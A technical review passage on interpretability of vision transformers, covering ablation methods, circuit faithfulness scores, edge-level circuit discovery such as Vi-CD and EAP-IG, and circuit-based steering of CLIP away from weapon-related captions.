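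Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of whole layers with their averages, starting from the last layer. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy soon fell to zero. In four models trained on ImageNet, it declined gradually and reached zero only after they had replaced more than half the layers. They conclude that these models encode useful class information redundantly across layers. The ViT-B/32 in the SAMD experiment was also trained on ImageNet, so the three heads with the highest cosines may be only some of those that write evidence for the class. Reversing those three could still outweigh the remaining evidence, because it subtracts from the class's logit.

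### Explained variance and a stricter control

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads for a chosen concept by explained variance instead of average similarity. It studies models that generate text, some of which also take images as input. Each word or word fragment has a row in the model's final matrix, much like a class row in a ViT. The method approximates a head's outputs over many examples using the rows for words related to the concept. At each step, the algorithm adds the row that correlates most with what remains unexplained, then refits all the coefficients. The head's score is the fraction of its outputs' variance that the rows explain. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on this method, relates the algorithm to TEXTSPAN.

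Like the cosine, the explained fraction is higher for heads whose output lies mostly along the concept direction. For a single output and a single concept direction, the explained fraction of the squared length equals the cosine squared. It is 90% for the head that wrote (0.3, 0.1) and 36% for the head that wrote (3, 4).

Basile and colleagues used controls that address the main gap in the ViT-B/32 experiment. They compared the effect of reversing the selected heads with that of reversing ten random sets of the same size from the same layers. They also tested heads selected by projection, ranking them by the average logit they give to the concept's words.

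In a question-answering test on the language model Mistral-7B, they looked for heads specialised in country names. Reversing eight or more of the selected heads, out of about a thousand, clearly reduced accuracy on questions whose answer is a country, and more gradually on other questions. Reversing random sets of heads had little effect. Reversing the heads with the highest average logits reduced accuracy equally on both kinds of question, so those heads were important but not specific to countries.

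Basile and colleagues also report that editing about 1% of heads can suppress or strengthen concepts in image classification and captioning. Those heads are in the language model that receives the image information, so the result doesn't show that heads inside a ViT specialise in the same way.

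## Testing heads by intervention

A high cosine with the zebra row suggests that a head matters for "zebra". To test this, researchers change the head's output while the model runs and measure how the prediction changes. SAMI rescales the output, but most experiments replace it, and the choice of replacement determines what the experiment measures.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A head's output on picture $x$ is $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average output over a reference set of pictures and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on $x$. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces it with $\mu$ and so removes only $\delta(x)$, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for language models. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another picture $x'$, which keeps $\mu$ but replaces $\delta(x)$ with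 $\delta(x')$.

Suppose a head adds 3.5 to the zebra logit on a picture of a zebra, 2 on average and 0.5 on a picture of a lorry. Ignoring how later layers respond, the three ablations have these effects:

| Ablation | New contribution | Change in logit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3.5 | What happens without any output from this head? |
| Mean | 2 | −1.5 | Does the head's information about this particular picture matter? |
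| Resample (lorry) | 0.5 | −3 | What happens if the head's information comes from the wrong picture? |

If a head adds 2 to the zebra logit on every picture, like the one that could have produced a misleading result in SAMD, zero ablation lowers the logit by 2, while mean and resample ablation leave it unchanged. The result from mean and resample ablation is the useful one for testing whether the head helps the model distinguish zebras from lorries.

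Mean ablation also depends on the reference set. A head's average output over all of ImageNet contains very little information about zebras, whereas its average over zebra pictures contains most of the information it usually outputs about them. Inserting the zebra average therefore removes only what distinguishes one zebra from another.

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second picture, which should differ from the first only in the thing under study. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use the two terms interchangeably. One can run the zebra picture and insert a head's activation from the picture without a zebra (patching the head out), or run the picture without a zebra and insert the head's activation from the zebra picture (patching it in). If either of two heads is enough for the model to recognise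 the zebra, patching out one of them changes nothing, but patching in one of them restores the prediction. If the model needs both heads, patching out one of them removes the prediction, but patching in only one does not restore it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They study single units in language models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one fact. If a unit has activation $a$ on one sentence and $a'$ on its partner, replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

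$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

The dose is 1 for the original activation, −1 for the partner's and 0 halfway between them. If the activations are 1 and −1, zero ablation has a dose of 0 and only erases the difference between them. If they are 6 and 2, zero ablation has a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. Replacing the activation with an average of 3 would have a dose of −0.5. Researchers who zero every unit therefore give each one a different dose, so a ranking of units by damage partly reflects the differences in dose.

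### States the model never meets

If a head's output is never close to zero on real images, the later layers haven't been trained to handle a zero output. Blacking out an image patch causes the same problem at the input.

Suppose a head adds 4 to the zebra logit on a picture of a zebra in the savannah, 3 because of the animal and 1 because of the grass. Blacking out the zebra might change the head's contribution to −2, because the black shape looks like part of something else. Patching in that activation would lower the logit by 6, of which only 3 comes from losing the zebra. On a picture of a kitchen, the head might contribute 0, so patching from it would lower the logit by 4, including 1 for the grass. If an inpainting program replaces the zebra with more savannah, the head still adds 1, so patching lowers the logit by 3, the correct figure for the animal.

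Inpainting keeps the background, so this comparison can't show whether the model relies on it. Testing that would require a second pair of pictures, with the same zebra against different backgrounds.

Even mean ablation disturbs the residual stream, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested for this by ablating whole attention layers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Mean ablation adds the layer's average output minus its actual output to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in shuffled order, so that (3, 0, −1) might become (−1, 3, 0). Shuffling preserves the size and location of the disturbance while removing its connection to what the layer computed.

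In DeiT-Small, mean ablation of a single layer reduced accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average. The largest gap between mean ablation and the shuffled control was 4.2 points, so what that layer had computed mattered. In the smallest MambaVision, a hybrid of attention and another kind of layer, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero. The drop in accuracy alone would not show that the layers' content mattered in that model, because a meaningless disturbance could cause the same damage.

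Shuffling is an imperfect control because it can move large numbers into positions that normally hold small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore also flipped signs at random, which keeps every magnitude in place, and got similar results for MambaVision.

### Scores for sets of heads

To test a circuit $C$, researchers ablate everything outside it. Let $m(C)$ be the average zebra logit, or some other measure, when only the components in $C$ work normally. Let $m(M)$ be the same measure for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ its value with everything ablated. Then

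$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M \setminus C$ is the model without the circuit. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply these formulas to three ViTs, using mean ablation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good despite the name.

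For example, suppose the full model gives a zebra logit of 10, ablating everything gives 2, the circuit alone gives 8 and the model without the circuit gives 5. Faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75, and completeness is (5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.375. The circuit alone recovers three quarters of the 8-point drop caused by ablating everything, but the rest of the model still recovers three eighths of it.

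The two scores add up to 1.125. If the circuit and the rest of the model added their contributions, the total would be 1. The larger total means that both can supply some of the same evidence. A total below 1 would mean that each depends on the other.

Faithfulness can exceed 1. In the example, a circuit that gave a logit of 14 would score 1.5. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit, probably because the circuit left out many components with the opposite effect. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, therefore uses two measures over a range of circuit sizes. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards scores above 1, while the area between the curve and 1 penalises them.

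The choice of measure $m$ also affects the result. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) uses accuracy for ViTs because layer normalisation can shrink the change in the logits even when the prediction changes. But accuracy does not reflect changes that leave the prediction the same, such as when an ablation cuts the zebra logit's lead over the horse logit from 5 to 0.5.

### One head at a time

The obvious way to find important heads is to remove each in turn. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025) did this in a ViT with 144 heads. The images were 100,000 synthetic spectrograms, which plot a sound's frequencies over time. Each contained a chirp, a tone that rises or falls in pitch, along with distractions such as axis labels, titles and colour bars. The model had to predict when the chirp began and its starting and ending frequencies.

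Bahador first labelled the heads by looking at their attention maps. Some heads in layer 4 and in layers 6 to 11 attended only to the chirp. One head in layer 1 seemed to detect text and another seemed to detect colour bars, while several heads in layers 2 and 3 seemed to detect edges and corners of the plot. Bahador then zeroed the weights of one head at a time, which raised the model's squared error by an average of 0.11% for heads in the first three layers and 0.34% for heads in layer 6.

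Bahador takes the threefold difference as evidence that deeper heads matter more, and suggests that one could remove some early heads to save computation. But both effects are tiny, and each test left the other 143 heads in place. The tests also don't check whether the heads are labeled correctly. A head that attends to a fixed corner of the picture would look like a text detector if the plots always had text there, and zeroing it would probably raise the error just as little. Moving or deleting the text and measuring the change in the head's output would be a better check.

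Removing a single head often has little effect. According to a review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that most of BERT's 144 heads mattered little when zeroed individually. One explanation is redundancy. If the zebra logit leads by 4 and two heads contribute 3 each to that lead, the model still predicts a zebra after one is removed, but not after both are.

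*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how much the effect of removing heads together can differ from the sum of their individual effects in a language model. The model's accuracy on the test task was 0.843. Removing four selected heads one at a time lowered it to 0.831, 0.807, 0.772 and 0.596, and these individual losses add up to 0.366. Removing all four together lowered it to 0.151, a loss of 0.692, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no such effect. All four selected heads were in the first layer, where heads work in parallel, so removing one could not have changed the output of another. Presumably the later layers could still work after losing part of the information, but not after losing all of it.

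Kousar and Zia found the same pattern in vision. Removing all the layers of one type from MambaVision did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing each layer separately. Shuffled disturbances compounded far less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the layers computed together.

The other explanation is self-repair, in which later components make up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) illustrates how to measure it with a head that contributes 0.5 to the correct answer's logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a language model in which a later attention layer contributed substantially more after researchers removed an earlier one.

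This can look as if the model has a backup that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad and colleagues argue for something simpler. They found later units whose contribution to the answer changes along a straight line with the dose:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1 for the later unit. In the normal model, where $\lambda = 1$, the unit contributes −0.5, which counts against the answer. If researchers erase the earlier unit's signal, which contributed 3, $\lambda$ falls to 0 and the later unit's contribution rises by 1, to 0.5. The answer's lead therefore falls by 2 instead of 3. The later unit follows the same rule in both cases, so nothing has switched on.

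Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the earlier signal. The researchers had selected units whose outputs related to truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other units.

### Random joint masking in video transformers

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablates 75% of the heads at a time in models that answer questions about pictures, because removing a single head made little difference for most samples.

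Kowal, Dave and colleagues, in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, combine joint removal with a search for concepts inside each head. Their method, VTCD, needs no labelled examples. It works as follows:

1. Run about 30 videos through the model and record each head's keys at every position and moment.
2. Divide each video into "tubelets", connected regions of space and time with similar keys, and average the keys within each.
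3. Cluster the tubelets from all the videos. Each cluster is a concept, which a person can interpret by looking at where it occurs.
4. Draw thousands of random sets of concepts from all heads and layers. For each set, zero the features wherever its concepts occur and measure the drop in performance.

With $K$ random sets $C_1, \dots, C_K$, the importance of concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[i \in C_k]\,(D_0 - D_k)$$

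where $D_0$ is the model's normal performance and $D_k$ its performance with set $k$ masked. Suppose the model needs either concept A or concept B and makes no use of concept C. Masking any one of them changes nothing, so all three seem unimportant. If one masks them in pairs, only the pair of A and B makes the model fail. The scores are then 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 0 for C. With more concepts, an irrelevant one would also take some blame for whatever was masked alongside it, so only the differences between scores are informative.

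Kowal and colleagues evaluated VTCD on one model that tracks an object even when something hides it and another that classifies actions such as dropping something into a container. They removed concepts in order of importance and summarised the resulting performance curve in one score. To separate the two parts of the method, they also tried random crops of the video in place of tubelets, and masking one concept at a time in place of joint masking:

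| Regions and ranking | Tracking, most important first (lower is better) | Tracking, least important first (higher is better) | Actions, most important first (lower is better) | Actions, least important first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, single masking | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Crops, joint masking | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Tubelets, joint masking | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

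Joint masking made a big difference for the action model, but for the tracking model most of the improvement came from the tubelets. A gradient-based ranking did about as well as joint masking on tracking and much worse on actions. The test gives joint masking an advantage because it removes many concepts together, as joint masking does to produce its scores. Masking also sets features to zero, so the ranking describes a heavily damaged model that may rely on different concepts from the intact one.

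The same procedure can rank whole heads. Kowal and colleagues ranked the action model's heads on training videos of six kinds of spill, then tested the model on new videos. Removing the lowest-ranked third of the heads raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut the computation by a third. With half the heads removed, accuracy was still 37.8%. So some heads were lowering accuracy on these six classes, though they may well help with the many other classes the model no longer had to recognise. Kowal and colleagues don't report the effect of removing a random third of the heads, which would show how much of the gain depends on the ranking.

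VTCD also suggests how the tracking model works. The model's most important concept, in a head in layer 5, covers the target and objects that look like it (distractors). The second most important, in a head in layer 9, tracks the target throughout the video but also covers some distractors. Kowal and colleagues infer that the model first finds possible distractors and then uses this information to pick out the target. The second concept's overlap with distractors makes this inference less certain. Masking each concept also can't show that the layer 9 head uses the layer 5 head's output. Testing that would require intervening on the connection between them.

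### How much the details matter

Miller and colleagues identified six choices in any ablation experiment: the size of the components, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to remove information or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

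They then retested a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Its discoverers had measured faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference between the two names, as a percentage of the full model's, and had found 87% with mean ablation of heads at particular token positions. Ablating connections instead gave a median well over 100%. Using resample ablation instead of mean ablation lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position. Computing the mean over more sentences raised them.

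The circuit's score also depended on whether the average was taken before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The scores for individual sentences in the GPT-2 experiment also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still handle many sentences badly.

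Miller and colleagues argue that this is more than measurement error, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections supplies the token positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation. Three search algorithms that had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" using the same ablation as the algorithms. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they ablated and which task they expect the circuit to perform.

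Later studies of language models suggest that comparisons between circuits are more stable than the scores themselves. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits from five models on six tasks. Across pairs of tasks and circuits, the drop in accuracy under zero ablation correlated at 0.97 with the drop under mean ablation. But Li and Subramani measured the damage from removing a circuit, whereas most of Miller and colleagues' tests measured what a circuit could do alone, with nearly everything else ablated.

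That second kind of test seems more fragile. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In one model, a comparison set of heads outside the circuit scored highest for several languages when all other heads were zeroed. Removing that set, however, did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that activation patching made good scores easier to get, but that mean ablation produced much more complete circuits.

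Researchers have also begun to report several tests together. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports both a circuit's faithfulness and the effect of removing it, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each circuit with 100 random ones of the same size. Because averages can be misleading, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model.

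Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for ViT heads. Kousar and Zia come closest, but they ablate whole layers and don't score circuits, while Chen and colleagues use only mean ablation. ViT heads are likely to show the same sensitivity because a ViT's position embeddings are identical for every picture, much like the token positions in the compiled transformer. A head that passes on only the location of a patch could therefore be essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation.

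## From single heads to connected circuits

Ranking or ablating heads produces a list of heads that matter for "zebra". Two heads on the list might contribute independently to the zebra logit, or one might use the other's output. Kowal and colleagues' masking experiments did not establish which was true of the two heads in their video model. A circuit has to include any such connections between heads, as well as the heads themselves.

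### What an edge is

Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 11 receives a separate term from each earlier component. An edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is $u$'s term in the input of $v$. To cut the edge, researchers replace that term in the input of $v$ only, so that every other component still receives $u$'s normal output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input of $v$ as

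$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u\big)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on a second picture, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose head A in layer 3 writes 2 on a picture of a zebra and 0 when the zebra is removed. Head B in layer 11 writes 1 plus three times what it reads from A, and the zebra logit is the sum of the two outputs, 2 + 7 = 9. Cutting only the edge from A to the logit lowers the logit to 7, cutting only the edge from A to B lowers it to 3, and patching out A lowers it to 1. Patching out the head gives only the total loss of 8, while cutting the edges separately shows that 6 of it passes through B.

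*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) argues for searching over edges because heads in later layers build on what earlier ones computed. An edge between two heads is still a coarse unit. In a ViT, it covers all tokens at once and doesn't distinguish information that changes where the receiving head attends from information that changes what that head copies.

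### Removing edges one by one

Żukowska and colleagues call their method Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). It adapts ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Vi-CD works as follows:

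1. Take 128 pictures of a class that the model classifies correctly. Pair each with a version in which inpainting has replaced the object with background.
2. Run the model on the inpainted versions and store what every component writes.
3. Start with the complete graph of heads and MLPs and work backwards from the output. For one edge at a time, insert the stored value and measure the target logit difference, which is how much the logit of the class changes.
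4. If the change is smaller than a threshold $\delta$, leave the stored value in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore the edge.
5. Run the model with only the surviving edges intact and measure its accuracy on the class.

The appendix describes the fourth step in reverse, with edges below the threshold staying in the circuit. This must be a mistake or a different sign convention, because otherwise the search would discard the most important edges.

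ACDC normally measures the change in all the predicted probabilities. Żukowska and colleagues also tried this but preferred the logit, which they consider closer to the model's decision. They set a separate threshold for each class so that each circuit retained over 80% of the model's performance. In a supervised ViT-B, the threshold was 0.055 for "zebra" and 0.021 for "tabby cat". The size of a class circuit therefore depends partly on its threshold.

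Vi-CD leaves removed edges out for the rest of the search, which matters when a model has a backup. If either of two edges is enough for the model to recognise a zebra, testing each one with the other in place would miss both. Vi-CD removes the first one it tests, then finds that the other has become essential and keeps it. The resulting circuit works but omits one of the two edges the model can use, and which one it omits depends on the search order. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected ACDC's results.

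Because inpainting keeps the background, the removed edges still carry information about it, and the circuit has to supply only the evidence from the animal. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for objects, but it means a circuit with a tenth of the edges does not recognise the picture on its own.

### How many edges there are

ViT-B has twelve layers of twelve heads and one MLP. Counting the starting tokens as a component, layer $l$'s heads can read from $1 + 13(l-1)$ earlier components, and its MLP can also read from that layer's heads. The number of edges into heads is therefore

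$$12 \sum_{l=1}^{12} \big(1 + 13(l-1)\big) = 12 \times 870 = 10{,}440$$

Vi-CD reduces the number of edges by adding one attention-input node per layer, through which the layer's heads receive the residual stream. An earlier component then has one edge to the whole layer instead of twelve, one for each head.

| Edges into | Without shared nodes | With shared nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-input nodes | – | 870 |
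| Heads | 10,440 | 144 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 11,611 | 2,185 |

A figure for GPT-2 small, which also has twelve layers of twelve heads, supports the first total. Counting each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs triples the 10,440 and brings the total to 32,491, the number that Hanna and colleagues report. However, Miller and colleagues compared two libraries and found that their totals for the same model can differ.

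Vi-CD's appendix caps the search at 900 visited nodes, but the graph with shared nodes has only 170: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, 12 attention inputs, the starting tokens and the output. Either the cap never takes effect, or the program counts repeated visits or units smaller than these nodes.

With the shared node, the search takes about a fifth of the computation, but the circuit is less specific. If an edge from head A to layer 11's attention input remains in the circuit, every head in that layer still connected to the input receives A's output, so the circuit can't include a connection from A to one of these heads and exclude a connection from A to another. The video model left open whether one particular head uses another's output, and that question would remain partly open here too.

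### Estimating the effect from gradients

Vi-CD has to patch every edge at least once, and each test runs the model again. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. With $m$ for the class logit, the estimated effect of cutting an edge is

$$\Delta_{uv} \approx (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

The two forward passes, one on each picture, give $z_u$ and $z'_u$. The backward pass gives the gradient at the input of every component. For the edge from A to B, A's output changes by −2 and the logit rises by 3 per unit of B's input, so the estimated change in the logit is −6. The estimate is exact here because B responds linearly.

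Attention often doesn't respond linearly. Suppose a head divides its attention between a zebra's flank and the grass, and the flank's attention score is 5 higher. Softmax gives the flank a weight of 0.993. Cutting one edge lowers the flank's score by 10, so its weight falls to 0.007, a change of −0.987. At the original scores, the weight changes by only 0.0066 per unit, so a first-order estimate gives −0.066. EAP would underestimate this edge's effect on the head about fifteenfold because softmax is nearly flat at the original scores.

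EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues developed, averages the gradient over $n$ steps between the two inputs:

$$\Delta_{uv} \approx (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the starting tokens of the original and altered inputs. If the flank's score changes evenly along this path, its lead over the grass at five steps is −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The average slope is 0.098, and the estimate becomes −0.98, very close to the true value. In a ViT, the intermediate inputs also correspond to real images, whereas a mixture of two sentences doesn't correspond to a real sentence. The model's first step is linear, so mixing the tokens of two images is the same as mixing their pixels, and the images along the path show a zebra fading into grass.

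First-order estimates can also be too large. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP's scores with exact patching in a small language model. The two were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. EAP still recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that selecting a circuit depends more on how edges rank than on the size of their scores. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and ACDC to search the rest.

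Hanna and colleagues, however, argued that resembling a known circuit isn't enough, and tested whether the circuits could do the task. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The difference was among the largest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuit failed completely until it had 1,000 edges. It had kept many heads but none of their inputs. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

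*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) adds that a linear estimate can miss interactions between components. An EAP ranking also applies only to the output it was computed for. In a vision-language model that locates partly hidden objects, *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) used EAP to find the edges most important for producing coordinates. Removing them lowered a detection measure by 0.063, less than the 0.134 drop from removing random edges. The test was small, since only 27 of the 100 candidate examples qualified for the scoring.

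### Vi-CD against the gradient methods

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG at 3, 5 and 10 steps, and random edge removal. On the supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits classified pictures of their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges, which would be fewer than about 220 by the count above. EAP-IG needed far more edges for similar accuracy at every step count, and EAP did little better than random removal. In a CLIP model, the gradient methods also had low accuracy until the circuits became much larger. Overall, Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser than equally accurate ones from EAP-IG.

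EAP may fail here because the input changes so much. In GPT-2's tasks, the two sentences usually differ by a word, whereas here a whole animal disappears, so EAP has to estimate the effect of a much bigger change from a gradient taken at the original picture. But this doesn't explain why EAP-IG, which averages gradients along the path between the two inputs, still needs ten times as many edges.

Unlike EAP-IG, Vi-CD measures each edge's effect exactly and after earlier removals have taken effect. The benchmark can't show how much each difference contributes, because it doesn't include a method that patches every edge exactly in the intact model and then keeps the top scorers. Exactness may not be the main reason for Vi-CD's sparser circuits, since Hanna and colleagues' exact scores didn't always beat EAP-IG. Removing edges in sequence could account for much of the sparsity, because when two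 edges can replace each other, it drops one. If so, part of the tenfold advantage comes from leaving out backup edges that exist in the model.

The accuracy test also favours Vi-CD, which selects edges using the same kind of replacement as the test. Because the test pictures all belong to one class, high accuracy doesn't show whether the search dropped edges that normally count against "zebra", or whether the circuit would also call a horse a zebra. A circuit still can't pass by ignoring the picture, because the removed edges carry activations from a version without the object. In the main text, the benchmark covers every ImageNet class, but the appendix lists thresholds for only twenty.

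### Circuits for related classes

Żukowska and colleagues compare circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 200 edges each and share 100, their similarity is 100/300, or 0.33. Two sets of 200 edges drawn at random from 2,185 would share about 18 and have a similarity of about 0.05.

In CLIP, the circuit for the Pembroke corgi overlapped more with the circuit for the Cardigan corgi than with those for revolvers or tench. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. Circuits for the same class from different image samples overlap only partly, with similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, so a second comparison used only the edges that appeared in every run. Dog breeds again shared more of these edges with each other than with unrelated classes.

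Żukowska and colleagues conclude that the model reuses pathways for similar categories. The pattern fits this conclusion, but the same edge can carry different vectors for different classes. The two corgi classes also look alike and have similar class vectors, so one would expect their evidence to pass through many of the same late heads.

Overlap between two circuits is also a poor guide to whether one can perform the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2's circuits for naming a city's country and for naming the category something belongs to. The two circuits shared 58% of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task. Running the Pembroke circuit on pictures of Cardigans would test shared computation more directly than counting common edges.

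### Combining two class circuits

If circuits are separate mechanisms, joining the circuits for two classes should produce one that recognises both. Żukowska and colleagues tested this in CLIP with ten ImageNet classes. They extracted twenty circuits per class, kept those that retained at least 80% accuracy, and formed eight unions for each pair of classes. The unions could classify images from both classes without further training. The researchers take this as evidence that CLIP organises its computation into separable mechanisms.

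That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Running the union of the tench and church circuits on an image of a tench keeps every edge of the tench circuit intact and lets some extra edges carry their normal activations. This will usually bring the model closer to its ordinary behaviour, so the tench circuit should keep working unless the extra edges carry misleading evidence. Adding an equal number of random edges to the tench circuit would show whether the church circuit interferes less than random edges do. Żukowska and colleagues instead describe a comparison with circuits made entirely of random edges, which are easier to outperform.

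They also searched directly for circuits that tell two classes apart, using equal numbers of pictures from both. Most of the edges in these circuits had already appeared in the circuits for each class. This fits better with general machinery for recognising objects than with separable mechanisms for each class. However, an edge counted as belonging to a class if it had appeared in any run for that class, which makes shared edges easier to find.

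### Steering with weapon circuits

One test that doesn't depend on overlap is to change a circuit's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Żukowska and colleagues did this for text pasted onto pictures and for RoCOCO, a benchmark in which CLIP matches everyday photographs with captions. RoCOCO inserts words for dangerous things, such as weapons, into some captions and measures how often a harmless picture retrieves one of these altered captions.

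The researchers used circuits for the classes "assault rifle", "revolver" and "rifle". For every component $j$ that sends information along a circuit's edges, they have a direction $v_{j,p}$ at each token $p$ that represents the unwanted content. If $h_p$ is the component's output there, they replace it with

$$h_p - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_p)\,v_{j,p}, \qquad c_p = \frac{h_p \cdot v_{j,p}}{\|v_{j,p}\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

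This removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the direction wherever the output contains a positive amount of it. If the output is (3, 4), the direction is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the new output is (1.8, 4). Without steering, the model retrieved altered captions at a rate of 11.68%. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the rates were:

| Class | Steering the class circuit | Steering random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% |
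| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% |

The circuits more than halved the rate without harming ordinary retrieval, where the correct caption came first for 42.0% to 43.5% of pictures, up from 40.4%. Random sets of edges produced about two fifths of the reduction, which Żukowska and colleagues attribute to a general effect of suppressing activations. The rest is good evidence that the search found places where removing weapon-related directions is unusually effective.

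The steering result is weaker evidence about the connections. Steering changes a component's output using a formula that depends on that component but not on which component receives the output. A list of the same senders, without any edges, might have worked equally well. Steering the same number of heads and MLPs, chosen by their individual effects, would help show whether the edges added anything.

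### From classes to attributes

Vi-CD defines each circuit by a class and does not label its parts. The zebra circuit contains whatever edges the model needs when the whole animal is removed, so it combines stripes, hooves and head shape without identifying which edge carries stripes. Overlap with the tiger circuit would not identify that edge either, because the two animals also share legs and fur.

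Żukowska and colleagues expect newer inpainting methods to be able to change an attribute while leaving the object in place, which could let the method apply to stripes. One might pair an image of a zebra with an image of the same animal in a plain brown coat. Keeping the zebra logit as the measure would find the edges through which stripes affect "zebra". Replacing it with CLIP's similarity to the word "striped" would find the edges through which the model represents stripes, whether or not they affect the class. The two circuits could differ, just as a concept that a classifier can detect may have no effect on the prediction.

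Making the pairs remains difficult. *Beyond Patching* (2026) observes that even in language models, such pairs are feasible for sentences built from a template but much harder to make for natural behaviour. In images, a zebra without stripes also looks unusual, and the model may respond to that as well as to the missing stripes.

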